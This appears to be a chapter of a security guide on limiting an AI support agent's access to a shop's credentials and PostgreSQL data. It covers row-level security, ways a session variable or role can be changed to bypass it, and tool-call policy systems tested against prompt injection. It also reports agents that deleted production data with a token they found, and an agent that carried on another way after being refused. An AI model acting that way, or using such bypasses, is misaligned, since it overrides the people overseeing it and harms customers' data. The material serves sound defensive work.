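When a credential leaks, the owner's first priority should be to revoke it, so that the service that issued it stops accepting it. If nobody appears to be misusing the key, the shop can install a replacement before revoking the old one to avoid an interruption. If someone is already booking deliveries with it, the shop should revoke it immediately and do without parcel tracking until the new key is ready.

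A broker makes keys easier to replace. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a developer who changes a key in the vault doesn't need to restart any sessions, because running sessions use the new value on their next call. But removing a key from the vault doesn't revoke it. Anthropic can erase its own copy, but the courier will accept the old key until the shop asks the courier to revoke it.

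The owner also has to look for tokens obtained with the leaked key, since these may still work after the key itself stops working. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a newer individual draft, proposes cascading revocation, in which cancelling one credential also cancels those that depend on it.

Next, the owner should search for copies of the key, including encoded forms, in logs, conversation records, traces, agent memory and any other system that received the text. Staff should avoid pasting the full key into tools that save searches. Once the key is disabled, the copies no longer grant access, but they show who could have read it. Other secrets often appear near the key. If an error printed the whole environment, for example, the shop would have to replace every credential in it.

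Finally, the owner should review how the key was used since it first leaked, which may be long before anyone noticed. In the shop's case, the leak began with the first failed parcel lookup. The courier's records could show requests from unfamiliar addresses or deliveries that the shop never booked. Some misuse may be impossible to distinguish from the agent's normal work, especially if several programs share the key.

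Hartman also recommends planting canary credentials, fake credentials that nothing should use, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm. A fake administrator password in the shop's `.env` file would reveal a thief, or an agent that had gone looking for credentials, if either tried to use it.

Deleting the message that exposed the key does not replace any of these steps, because other copies remain. Even if the shop deleted every copy, it could not know whether someone had already written the key down.

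## Restricting what an agent may do in a database

A broker can hide the database password from the shop's agent, but the agent can still do anything the password permits. `support_app` can read and change every row in three tables, so one bad query could expose or overwrite all of them. The shop can limit that damage by giving the agent a database role with far fewer permissions.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

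Models sometimes break access rules given in a prompt, but no email or planted instruction can change how a database checks a role's permissions. This protection can leave requests unanswered. Fei and colleagues give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The analyst's role can read sales figures but not employees' departments. A model may write a query that would answer the question correctly, but the database rejects it. The data is safe, but the analyst gets no answer and cannot tell whether a different query would have been allowed. It therefore helps to tell the model what its role can read, as long as the database still enforces the limit, so that a model that misunderstands its permissions causes a failed query instead of a leak.

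### A role for the support agent

The shop's agent needs to look up a customer's orders and correct a delivery address. An administrator can set up a role for this in a few lines of SQL:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;

CREATE VIEW support_orders WITH (security_invoker = true) AS
    SELECT id, customer_id, status, parcel, delivery_address
    FROM orders;

GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, status, parcel, delivery_address),
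      UPDATE (delivery_address)
    ON orders, support_orders TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders TO support_agent
    USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

The view is a saved query that shows the model only the columns it needs. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads its table with the permissions of the view's owner. If `shop_admin` owned both the view and the table, the row-level rules would not apply, and the agent could read every customer's orders through the view. The `security_invoker` option, available since PostgreSQL 15, makes the view use the permissions of the role that queries it. The agent then also needs access to the view's columns in the table, so the GRANT command covers both the view and the table.

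The agent can change only the `delivery_address` column. Its role can't delete rows, alter tables or access payments. The code doesn't explicitly forbid these actions, because a new role has none of these permissions until someone grants them.

The last command creates the row-level policy. Before the agent's first query, the application runs `SET app.customer_id = '1187'`, which stores the customer's number as a session variable, a named value attached to the database connection. PostgreSQL then shows the agent only rows with that customer number. If the application does not set the number, the query fails and returns no rows.

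Turning on row-level security also affects roles that no policy covers. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, these roles can't see or change any rows, even if they have permission to use the table. Any part of the shop that still connects as `support_app` would therefore get no rows from the orders table until an administrator added a policy for that role.

### Testing the design

Suppose customer 1187 placed order 4417 and someone else placed order 4418. The agent's SQL would have these results:

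| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read order 4417 | PostgreSQL returns the order |
| Read order 4418 | No rows, and no error |
| Read the payments table | Permission denied |
| Change the status of order 4417 | Permission denied |
| Change the address without a WHERE clause | All of this customer's orders change, but nobody else's |
| Delete an order or drop the table | PostgreSQL refuses |
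| Set `app.customer_id` to 52 and read the orders again | PostgreSQL returns customer 52's orders |

The empty result for order 4418 stops a stranger from learning whether the order exists. It also means the agent can't tell a hidden order from a missing one, so it may keep searching or give a wrong explanation.

#### Changing the session variable

The failure in the last test is serious. *postgres row level security in practice* describes policies based on a session variable as a common pattern for applications that serve many customers. This pattern works when a programmer has written all the SQL, but the shop's agent writes its own, and PostgreSQL lets any role change a variable of this kind. A customer who persuades the agent to change the variable with one extra command can therefore read someone else's orders.

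A filter that allows only SELECT commands would not prevent this, because a SELECT can call `set_config`, which changes the variable. Setting the correct number again before every query helps, but may not be enough. PostgreSQL can check the policy on each row as it reads the table, so a `set_config` call in the same query could change the number between rows.

The policy needs to depend on something the agent's SQL can't change. PostgreSQL's own examples compare each row with `current_user`, the role running the query. The shop could create a login role for each customer and change the policy to match:

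```sql
CREATE ROLE customer_1187 LOGIN IN ROLE support_agent;

ALTER POLICY own_orders ON orders
    USING ('customer_' || customer_id = current_user);
```

The application now has to log in as `customer_1187` from the start. If it logged in as a shared role and switched with `SET ROLE`, the agent could switch again to another customer's role. Thousands of login roles are awkward to manage, so this design makes sense only if the agent needs to write its own SQL.

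#### Roles and commands that avoid the policy

Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row-level security, and a table's owner normally does too. The agent in the Supabase demonstration had an exempt role. An administrator can apply the policies to the owner with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`, but the owner can remove that setting. The agent should therefore never connect as `shop_admin`. Developers should also run tests as the agent's role, because an owner usually sees every row even when the policy works.

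Row-level security doesn't cover some operations. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table, ignores the policies, so an administrator should not grant permission to use it. PostgreSQL also ignores the policies when it checks that a value is unique or that a reference points to an existing row. If a role could add orders and choose their numbers, an error about a duplicate would reveal that a hidden order existed. The support agent can't add orders, so it can't discover hidden orders this way.

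Stored functions need a separate check. PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function by default, and some functions run with their owner's permissions. If `shop_admin` created such a function to issue refunds, the agent could call it unless an administrator had removed the default permission to run it.

### Read-only modes and read-only roles

For an agent that only needs to read data, a role with no permission to write is safer than a read-only transaction. SQL that ends the transaction can also end its protection, as with the faulty PostgreSQL server. A session can also change the setting that makes its transactions read-only by default, but it can't give its own role new permissions.

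Blocking particular commands is weaker still. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by writing SQL. Its safeguards block nine kinds of statement, including `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `DROP`. The list does not include `DO`, which runs a block of code in PostgreSQL, or a `SELECT` that calls a function to change data. A read-only role would make such gaps matter much less, though it still shouldn't have access to functions that write with another user's permissions.

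### Permitted updates that are still wrong

The new role still lets the agent send all of a customer's orders to one address by mistake. The database would also accept a misspelled street or a new address for a parcel that has already shipped.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) measured this kind of mistake in agents that handle tasks such as flight bookings. With one low-cost agent, 78% of the observed failures left the data in a wrong state without producing a tool error. The paper also tested checks that compare each proposed change with the current data and block changes that break a known rule. These checks helped when the tools accepted any well-formed request, but added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced the rules.

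The shop can build the same kind of check into the update. An address correction should apply to one order, belonging to this customer, that the shop hasn't yet shipped:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET delivery_address = $1
WHERE id = $2 AND customer_id = $3 AND status = 'packing';
```

If any condition fails, the command changes nothing, and the tool can return a prepared error message. It still can't detect a misspelled street.

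### Fixed operations or free-form SQL

The developer could put this command in a tool called `change_address`. The model would supply the new address and the order number, and the application would supply the customer's number. With a few similar tools for reading orders, the shop could remove `run_query`.

This also makes it safe for the application to use the session variable `app.customer_id`, because the model can no longer run SQL that changes it. The shop should still keep the restricted role, in case a developer makes a mistake in one of the tools.

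The drawback of fixed operations is that someone has to anticipate what customers will ask. Suppose a customer wants to know which of last winter's orders went to her old flat. With free-form SQL, the model can answer in one query. With fixed operations, it may have to list all her orders and pick out the right ones itself. That works for a dozen orders but not for an analyst's ten million rows.

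Fixed operations are the better choice for the support agent, because its requests are predictable and anyone can email it. Free-form SQL is easier to justify for an analyst's agent, preferably with a read-only role that can access only the necessary tables. That role will not prevent every disclosure. In the tax example from Wang and colleagues, a user worked out one person's tax by subtracting one permitted total from another.

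*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a compromise in which a model writes the SQL but ordinary code displays the results. No model reads them, so instructions planted in the database can't influence one. This design prevents the agent from using the result of one query to decide on the next. Database permissions are still necessary because a malicious user could ask for data they shouldn't see.

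Fixed operations can still be dangerous if they are too powerful. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes tools for a database used to test European railway signalling. Each operation takes inputs of a set type and leaves a log entry, but the operations include `delete_entity` and `reset_database`. The project limits the risk by keeping the authoritative rules and scenario files outside the model's control and checking them with other software. A shop that let an agent run `reset_database` on its live orders would not have this protection.

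### Carrying the customer's identity to the database

All these designs depend on the application correctly identifying the customer to the database. The sender's address on an email is easy to forge, so the shop should have customers sign in before the agent discusses their orders. Signing in also produces a token that identifies the customer, and programs can pass that identity to one another using a standard called OAuth token exchange.

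Suppose the shop moves its order tools to an MCP server:

1. The customer signs in. The shop's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the support application a token that identifies her.
2. The application exchanges it for a token that is valid only at the order server. The new token still identifies customer 1187, but its scope covers only reading orders and changing addresses. It can also name the agent, so that the logs record who acted for whom.
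3. The application attaches the new token to each tool call. The model never receives it.
4. The order server checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether it was meant for this server.
5. The order server passes the customer's identity to the database, and PostgreSQL applies the row-level policy.

The fourth step stops someone from using a token meant for another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to take this step and requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token. It also bars a server from passing on a token it received from a client. For example, the order server needs a separate token to contact the courier. If it passed on the customer's token, the courier could use that token to read her orders.

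Some developers have had to change existing software to follow this rule. Glama's *ADR-005* records a decision to stop passing tokens through an MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing system, even if the change broke existing installations.

Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) rules, servers should also tell clients which scopes a request needs, so that clients don't ask for more. These rules do not cover every server. In the November 2025 version, authorisation was optional, and servers that communicate through standard input and output were supposed to take credentials from their environment instead. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the network security company Tigera, points out that the July 2026 changes mainly improve how a client proves its identity to a server. Developers still have to decide whether to allow each request, how one agent may act for another, and what to log.

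The developer is also responsible for the connection to the database. If the order server runs only fixed operations, it can set `app.customer_id` from the verified token. If it runs free-form SQL, it should log in as the customer's own role. PostgreSQL 18 accepts OAuth tokens for logins if an administrator installs a module to validate them. The order server would need another exchange to get a token meant for the database.

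The Agentic AI Foundation describes an MCP extension that lets a company's administrators decide which employees and applications can use each server, so employees don't have to approve every connection themselves. BinoyOza-okta, who proposed adding the extension to the protocol's Python kit, describes two token exchanges. The company's sign-in system first exchanges the employee's sign-in token for one that identifies the employee to an MCP server. The application then exchanges that second token for an access token.

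An employee's identity can still give an agent too much power. A manager may have permission to read every customer's payments but seldom do so, whereas an agent with the manager's access might read them all during a routine task. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone and Akidau, 2026) proposes a system in which the data's owner sets the maximum access and a separate policy for each agent can only reduce it. The shop could likewise give a manager's agent access to orders but not payments, even if the manager can see both.

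### Checking tool calls against a policy

Once the agent has read a row, database permissions can't stop it from emailing that row to the wrong person, because `send_reply` doesn't involve the database. Several research systems address this by checking tool calls against a policy before the calls run. The three below were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read.

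#### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, an access control system that records how information moves between agents, tools and document collections. Developers label each of these, for example by how trustworthy its content is or how much harm a tool could do. A policy then specifies a path that information may take, a condition on the labels, and what to do if both match.

One SEAgent policy, for example, covers every path from an agent to a tool, including paths through other agents. It blocks the call if the first agent is unverified and the tool's sensitivity is above the lowest level. This policy stopped the attack in which a search agent persuaded a smart lock agent to open the front door.

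Another policy blocks sensitive changes that follow from unfiltered outside content. If the shop's agent used a tool to fetch emails, this policy could block every address correction, because the customer's request would itself be outside content. Ji and colleagues did not report how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks their policies blocked. On another benchmark, API-Bank, they found that false alarms affected none of the tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% of those with three or more.

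SEAgent also allows any call that no policy matches, so a developer who forgets a dangerous path leaves it open.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and blocks every call unless a rule allows it. Each rule applies to a tool's name and inputs. For the shop, a rule could allow `change_address` only when the order number is 4417.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program then compares the policies using formal logic. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

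A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval only if it allows something the old policy blocked. The approval can come from a person or an automatic setting. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

In the main tests, all these changes were approved automatically to represent a careless user, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded. These results are from GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the benefit is smaller when the model itself resists more attacks.

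Progent is a poor fit for the shop's agent because it assumes that the user's request is harmless. If a customer asked for a refund on order 4418, the model might write a policy allowing it, even if the order was someone else's. The shop could add fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones, but it would have to get those rules right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also criticises Progent for depending on correct policies, and notes that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the text of an agent's answer.

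#### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the agent into a trusted part, which plans the task and can use powerful tools, and an untrusted part, which reads outside material and has few permissions. Its policy consists of labels that mark which sources are trustworthy and which tools are powerful.

The trusted part receives an identifier in place of any untrusted text, so it can pass the text along without reading it. The system warns the user before that text enters a powerful tool.

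Kim and colleagues counted a warning as a successful defence, because the user could then refuse. Their finding that no attacks succeeded therefore assumes that users read the warnings and choose correctly. The system averaged 1.49 warnings per task on AgentDojo, which may be enough for users to start approving actions out of habit. It also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that models process. All four models tested date from 2024.

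#### Results and costs

| System | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 39.14% to 0% on AgentDojo | Correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% on API-Bank with its memory feature on |
| Progent | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo; 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark | Little change in completed tasks |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | 81.44% to 0% on a modified AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | Completed tasks fell from 81.44% to 61.86% |

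The rows are not directly comparable because the tests used different attacks and settings. Kim and colleagues added attacks that give the agent false information but no instructions, which helps explain their higher starting rate. The unprotected agent in their test also completed 81.44% of its tasks, by coincidence.

With the memory feature on, SEAgent's score for tasks with two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, a larger loss than its average shows. Its score rose by about 2 percentage points for tasks with one tool and about 11 for tasks with three or more.

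#### Newer systems and remaining gaps

Newer work focuses more on where a tool's inputs come from. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that issues a token for each approved tool call, and a gateway that checks the token before the call runs. The system's policy can allow a payment the user requested but reject a recipient whose details came from a document the agent read.

Blocking access to a value doesn't always keep it secret. Millstone and Akidau tested their system with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business applications. Four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other information. In another trial, an agent used the number of rows left after filtering as a clue to hidden data. The tests did not cover controls on writing to production systems.

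These systems also have difficulty with free-form SQL. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a check can block only the effects that are visible at the point where it runs. When the agent calls `run_query`, a policy on tool calls has to work out which rows the SQL will affect, whereas for `change_address` it only has to compare the order number with the one it allows. Fixed operations therefore make these policies easier to write, as well as limiting the agent directly.

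A policy can still contain mistakes. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system for checking agents' tools, points out that rules can give consistent answers without being correct or complete. It recommends having other people write test scenarios, and deliberately changing the rules to see whether the tests detect the changes. The shop could do this by removing the customer condition from its row-level policy on a test database. If the test that reads order 4418 still passes, it does not detect that the condition is missing.

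## Approving, rehearsing and undoing risky operations

A restricted role limits the shop's agent to one customer's orders, but the agent can still change all of her orders when she asks it to change only one. The shop therefore needs ways to catch a wrong operation before it takes effect or reverse it afterwards.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

The usual safeguard is to show a person the command and wait for approval. To measure how well this works, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in 2026. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Claude Code also has an automated classifier that can approve or block commands for the user, and it blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

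| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

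The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and their own projects were not at risk, so the owner of a live database might read more carefully. But real users also seem to approve commands out of habit. They accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, yet reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness.

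Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically checked ones. Anthropic's safety monitoring had already flagged every session, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The comparison was also observational, and people who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic was assessing its own product in both studies.

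In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real overeager actions from sessions at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. That range includes the 11% of planted commands that the classifier missed in the later study, so the two results don't show whether real mistakes are harder to catch. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls in the earlier test.

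Willison accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense only if reviewers get few enough requests to read each one properly.

### Which operations need approval

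*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safeguards for the same coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. It argues that the second can be less safe because a tired reviewer starts to approve everything.

Perhaps few operations need a person's attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls and often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

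Reversibility alone is not enough to decide which operations need approval. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and the shop's agent sends one in almost every case. If staff had to approve every email, they would soon stop reading them. The shop could instead require approval for refunds, changes to several orders at once and anything that alters the database's structure.

Letting users write their own rules in advance has not worked well so far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with automated review and with human approval of each action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the study's 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and that the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to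 "ask", which brought back prompts the rules could have replaced.

### What an approval request should show

Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Suppose customer 1187 asks the shop to correct the address on order 4417, and a member of staff sees this:

```sql
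UPDATE orders SET delivery_address = '14 Mill Lane'
WHERE customer_id = 1187;
```

The customer and the address are both right, so a busy person may well approve it. But the command changes every order she has ever placed, including a present for her sister that the shop hasn't yet shipped. A better request makes this obvious:

| Item | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| Customer's request | Correct the address on order 4417 |
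| Exact target | Delivery addresses of all orders from customer 1187 |
| Environment | Production |
| Rows affected | 38 |
| Consequence | Two unshipped orders, 4417 and 4431, would both go to 14 Mill Lane |
| Can staff undo it? | Yes, until the parcels ship; the application has saved the old addresses |

The application should fill in the environment and the row count in an approval request, using the database connection and the command. If the model wrote them, the request could repeat the model's mistake. The agent at PocketOS, for example, would probably have described its deletion as a change to staging.

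In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details help. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has put raw invoice data in the attachment. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to spot the problem. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

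| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information seems to help, though only 20 people used each display. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best display, participants approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Real reviewers may do worse because harmful requests are much rarer in practice, so people don't expect them.

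Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back, and how. This can be hard to determine. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives draft reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft on only 75 of 148 tools, and usually rated the others as harder to undo. The shop should therefore test each recovery method before including it in an approval request.

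Staff should also be able to specify whether they are refusing one command or ruling out its purpose. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, after several refusals, a coding agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits. Approval should cover only the exact command the person saw, and any change to it should require a new request.

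### Counting the rows before saving the change

The shop can find out how many rows a command affects by running it inside a transaction, which lets the application cancel the change before it becomes permanent. Suppose the agent still uses `run_query`, and the developer has set a limit of one row for address corrections:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders SET delivery_address = '14 Mill Lane'
WHERE customer_id = 1187;
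-- PostgreSQL reports: UPDATE 38

ROLLBACK;
```

1. The application starts the transaction with `BEGIN`.
2. It runs the model's `UPDATE` command, and PostgreSQL reports 38 changed rows. Other connections still see the old addresses.
3. The application compares 38 with the limit of one and sends `ROLLBACK`, which restores all 38 addresses. If the count had been one, it would have sent `COMMIT` to make the change permanent.
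4. The application returns a prepared error to the model: "This command would change 38 orders. The limit is 1. Nothing has changed."
5. The model adds `AND id = 4417` and tries again. PostgreSQL reports one row, and the application commits the change.

The application has to control the transaction and accept only one command from the model at a time. Otherwise the model could include a `COMMIT` after its `UPDATE`, much as attackers could end the read-only transaction in the faulty PostgreSQL server.

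If the customer has moved house and wants several orders changed, the application can include the count when it asks staff for approval. It should roll back before asking, because an open transaction locks the affected rows and could hold up other work while someone decides. After approval, it runs the command again and checks that the count still matches.

A row limit doesn't catch a command that changes only one order, even if it is the wrong order. It can also miss indirect changes. If the database automatically deletes a customer's orders along with the customer, PostgreSQL reports one deleted row even when 38 orders were also deleted. Commands such as `DROP TABLE` report no row count at all, so the limit can't replace the restricted role.

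Before committing a change, the application can save what it would need to reverse that change. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools with one part that saves the existing state, one that makes the change and one that can restore the saved state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part would save a copy of the database's structure and all its rows. The shop's version needs to save only the old addresses, in a table that the agent can't alter.

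### Rehearsing on a copy

Larger changes, such as altering the structure of the orders table, need a fuller test. The shop can first restore a recent backup as a separate database and run the change there. Staff can then compare the tables, row counts and order totals with the originals, and check that the shop's software still works. If they don't want the agent to see real customers' details, they should replace those in the copy first. They should also remove working credentials for email, payments and the courier, or the rehearsal could send real messages and book real deliveries.

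The agent should do this work with a credential that is valid only for the test environment. Production needs its own credential, preferably in a separate account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members can't view its settings or logs. This restriction offers little protection if an agent finds a token for the whole account, as the agent at PocketOS did.

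Rehearsals can also inform automated approval. A command's effects often depend on the files it uses, so its text may not show what it will do. Caper, a system Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shall We Approve?*, runs each shell command in an isolated container and gives a model a short report of what happened. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

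In one test, a user asked for a routine database migration, but the project's migration command also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper restored it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the migration that the user needed.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 development tasks that can cause harm, and YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command does something destructive.

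| Approach | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code's automated approval | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Agent reviews its own changes (YoloFS) | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the YoloFS-Ext tasks. The Claude Code results don't reflect Anthropic's normal product because the researchers had an OpenAI model make the approval decisions. YoloFS did better in its developers' own tests, reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), where agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks. YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

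Restoring a container reverses only the changes inside it. If a rehearsed command changes the shop's live database over the network, restoring the container won't undo that change. Wu and colleagues therefore turned off network access during their tests. To rehearse usefully, the shop would need a copy of the database inside the isolated environment.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

Some mistakes will get past every check, and recovery is often difficult. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report serious losses, so these shares are probably lower among all mistakes.

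With delayed deletion, a service hides or disables data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, which gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's dashboard delayed deletion but its API did not, and this had caused trouble before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April 2026. The volume held their production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

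After the PocketOS deletion later that month, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* says the aim was to stop a runaway script or an overeager agent from erasing data with a single request. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

According to an automated reply in another support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway freezes a deleted volume and emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators. The link cancels the deletion and returns the volume to its original state. Until someone uses it, any application that depends on the volume stays offline. If a volume is deleted on a Friday evening, the deletion could become permanent before anyone reads the email on Monday.

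The delay protects the data no matter which token an agent has found, as long as that token can't also cancel the delay. A customer who deletes a volume on purpose loses little by waiting two days.

However, the delay covers only whole volumes. An agent can still empty the tables inside a volume, and the database will carry out the command at once. In *Volume data loss*, a customer who had never set up backups found empty tables on a healthy volume. According to Railway's automated reply, the loss had happened inside the database and no automatic snapshots were available to restore it.

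### Backups that the agent cannot delete

Point-in-time recovery can reverse this kind of loss. The service keeps periodic copies of the database and a continuous record of later changes. To recover, it starts from a copy and replays the changes up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before an agent deleted a table. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* offers this for the PostgreSQL and MySQL database systems. The customer has to turn it on beforehand because it can't recover anything from before the first copy.

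Railway creates the recovered database beside the live one, so staff can copy back only the missing rows. Restoring an entire database to an earlier state also removes legitimate changes made since then. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this problem with a table that an agent had created. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but also erased a row that someone else had since added.

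A backup is useful only if the mistaken operation doesn't delete it too. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* therefore recommends regular exports to separate storage, and says that only these survive the deletion of the volume or project. Its example keeps the exports in the same Railway project, but it also allows storage outside Railway. Storing them outside is safer, because a token with control over the whole account might be able to delete both the database and any exports kept on Railway.

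The shop could keep its exports with another provider, under an account whose password is not on the server. The program that uploads them needs permission to add files but not to delete or replace them. An agent that found the program's credential could then upload a useless file but could not destroy the good copies.

Staff should also practise restoring a backup. Railway's guide suggests loading one into a temporary database, checking the number of rows and some recent entries, and recording how long the restore took and how old the backup was. A practice run at PocketOS would have revealed how old its newest usable backup was. Staff can also learn from practice whether a restore removes newer backups, since Railway's two guides give conflicting answers.

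### What undo cannot repair

Waghmare and Sufi argue that a change can be fully undone only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program undoing the change can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Backups can satisfy only the first of these conditions.

If the support agent emails one customer's address to another, the recipient will still have it after the shop restores the database. The shop can cancel a leaked password, but it can't take back data that someone has already copied with it. A payment may be refundable, but the refund is a new transaction, and the customer may have gone without the money for days. An address correction is easy to reverse until the parcel ships, after which the shop needs the courier's help.

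*Cordon* (2026) describes a transaction system for agents that treats local changes separately from effects that others can see. The system can reverse local changes, but it has to hold back visible effects until they are approved, or compensate for them later.

The shop can apply the same idea to `send_reply`. If the agent emails the customer before the address correction is final, and the application then cancels it because it affects 38 orders, the customer has a confirmation of a change that never happened. The application should hold the email until it has committed the change, and discard the email if the change fails. Waiting a few more minutes would give staff a chance to stop an email that a later check flags.
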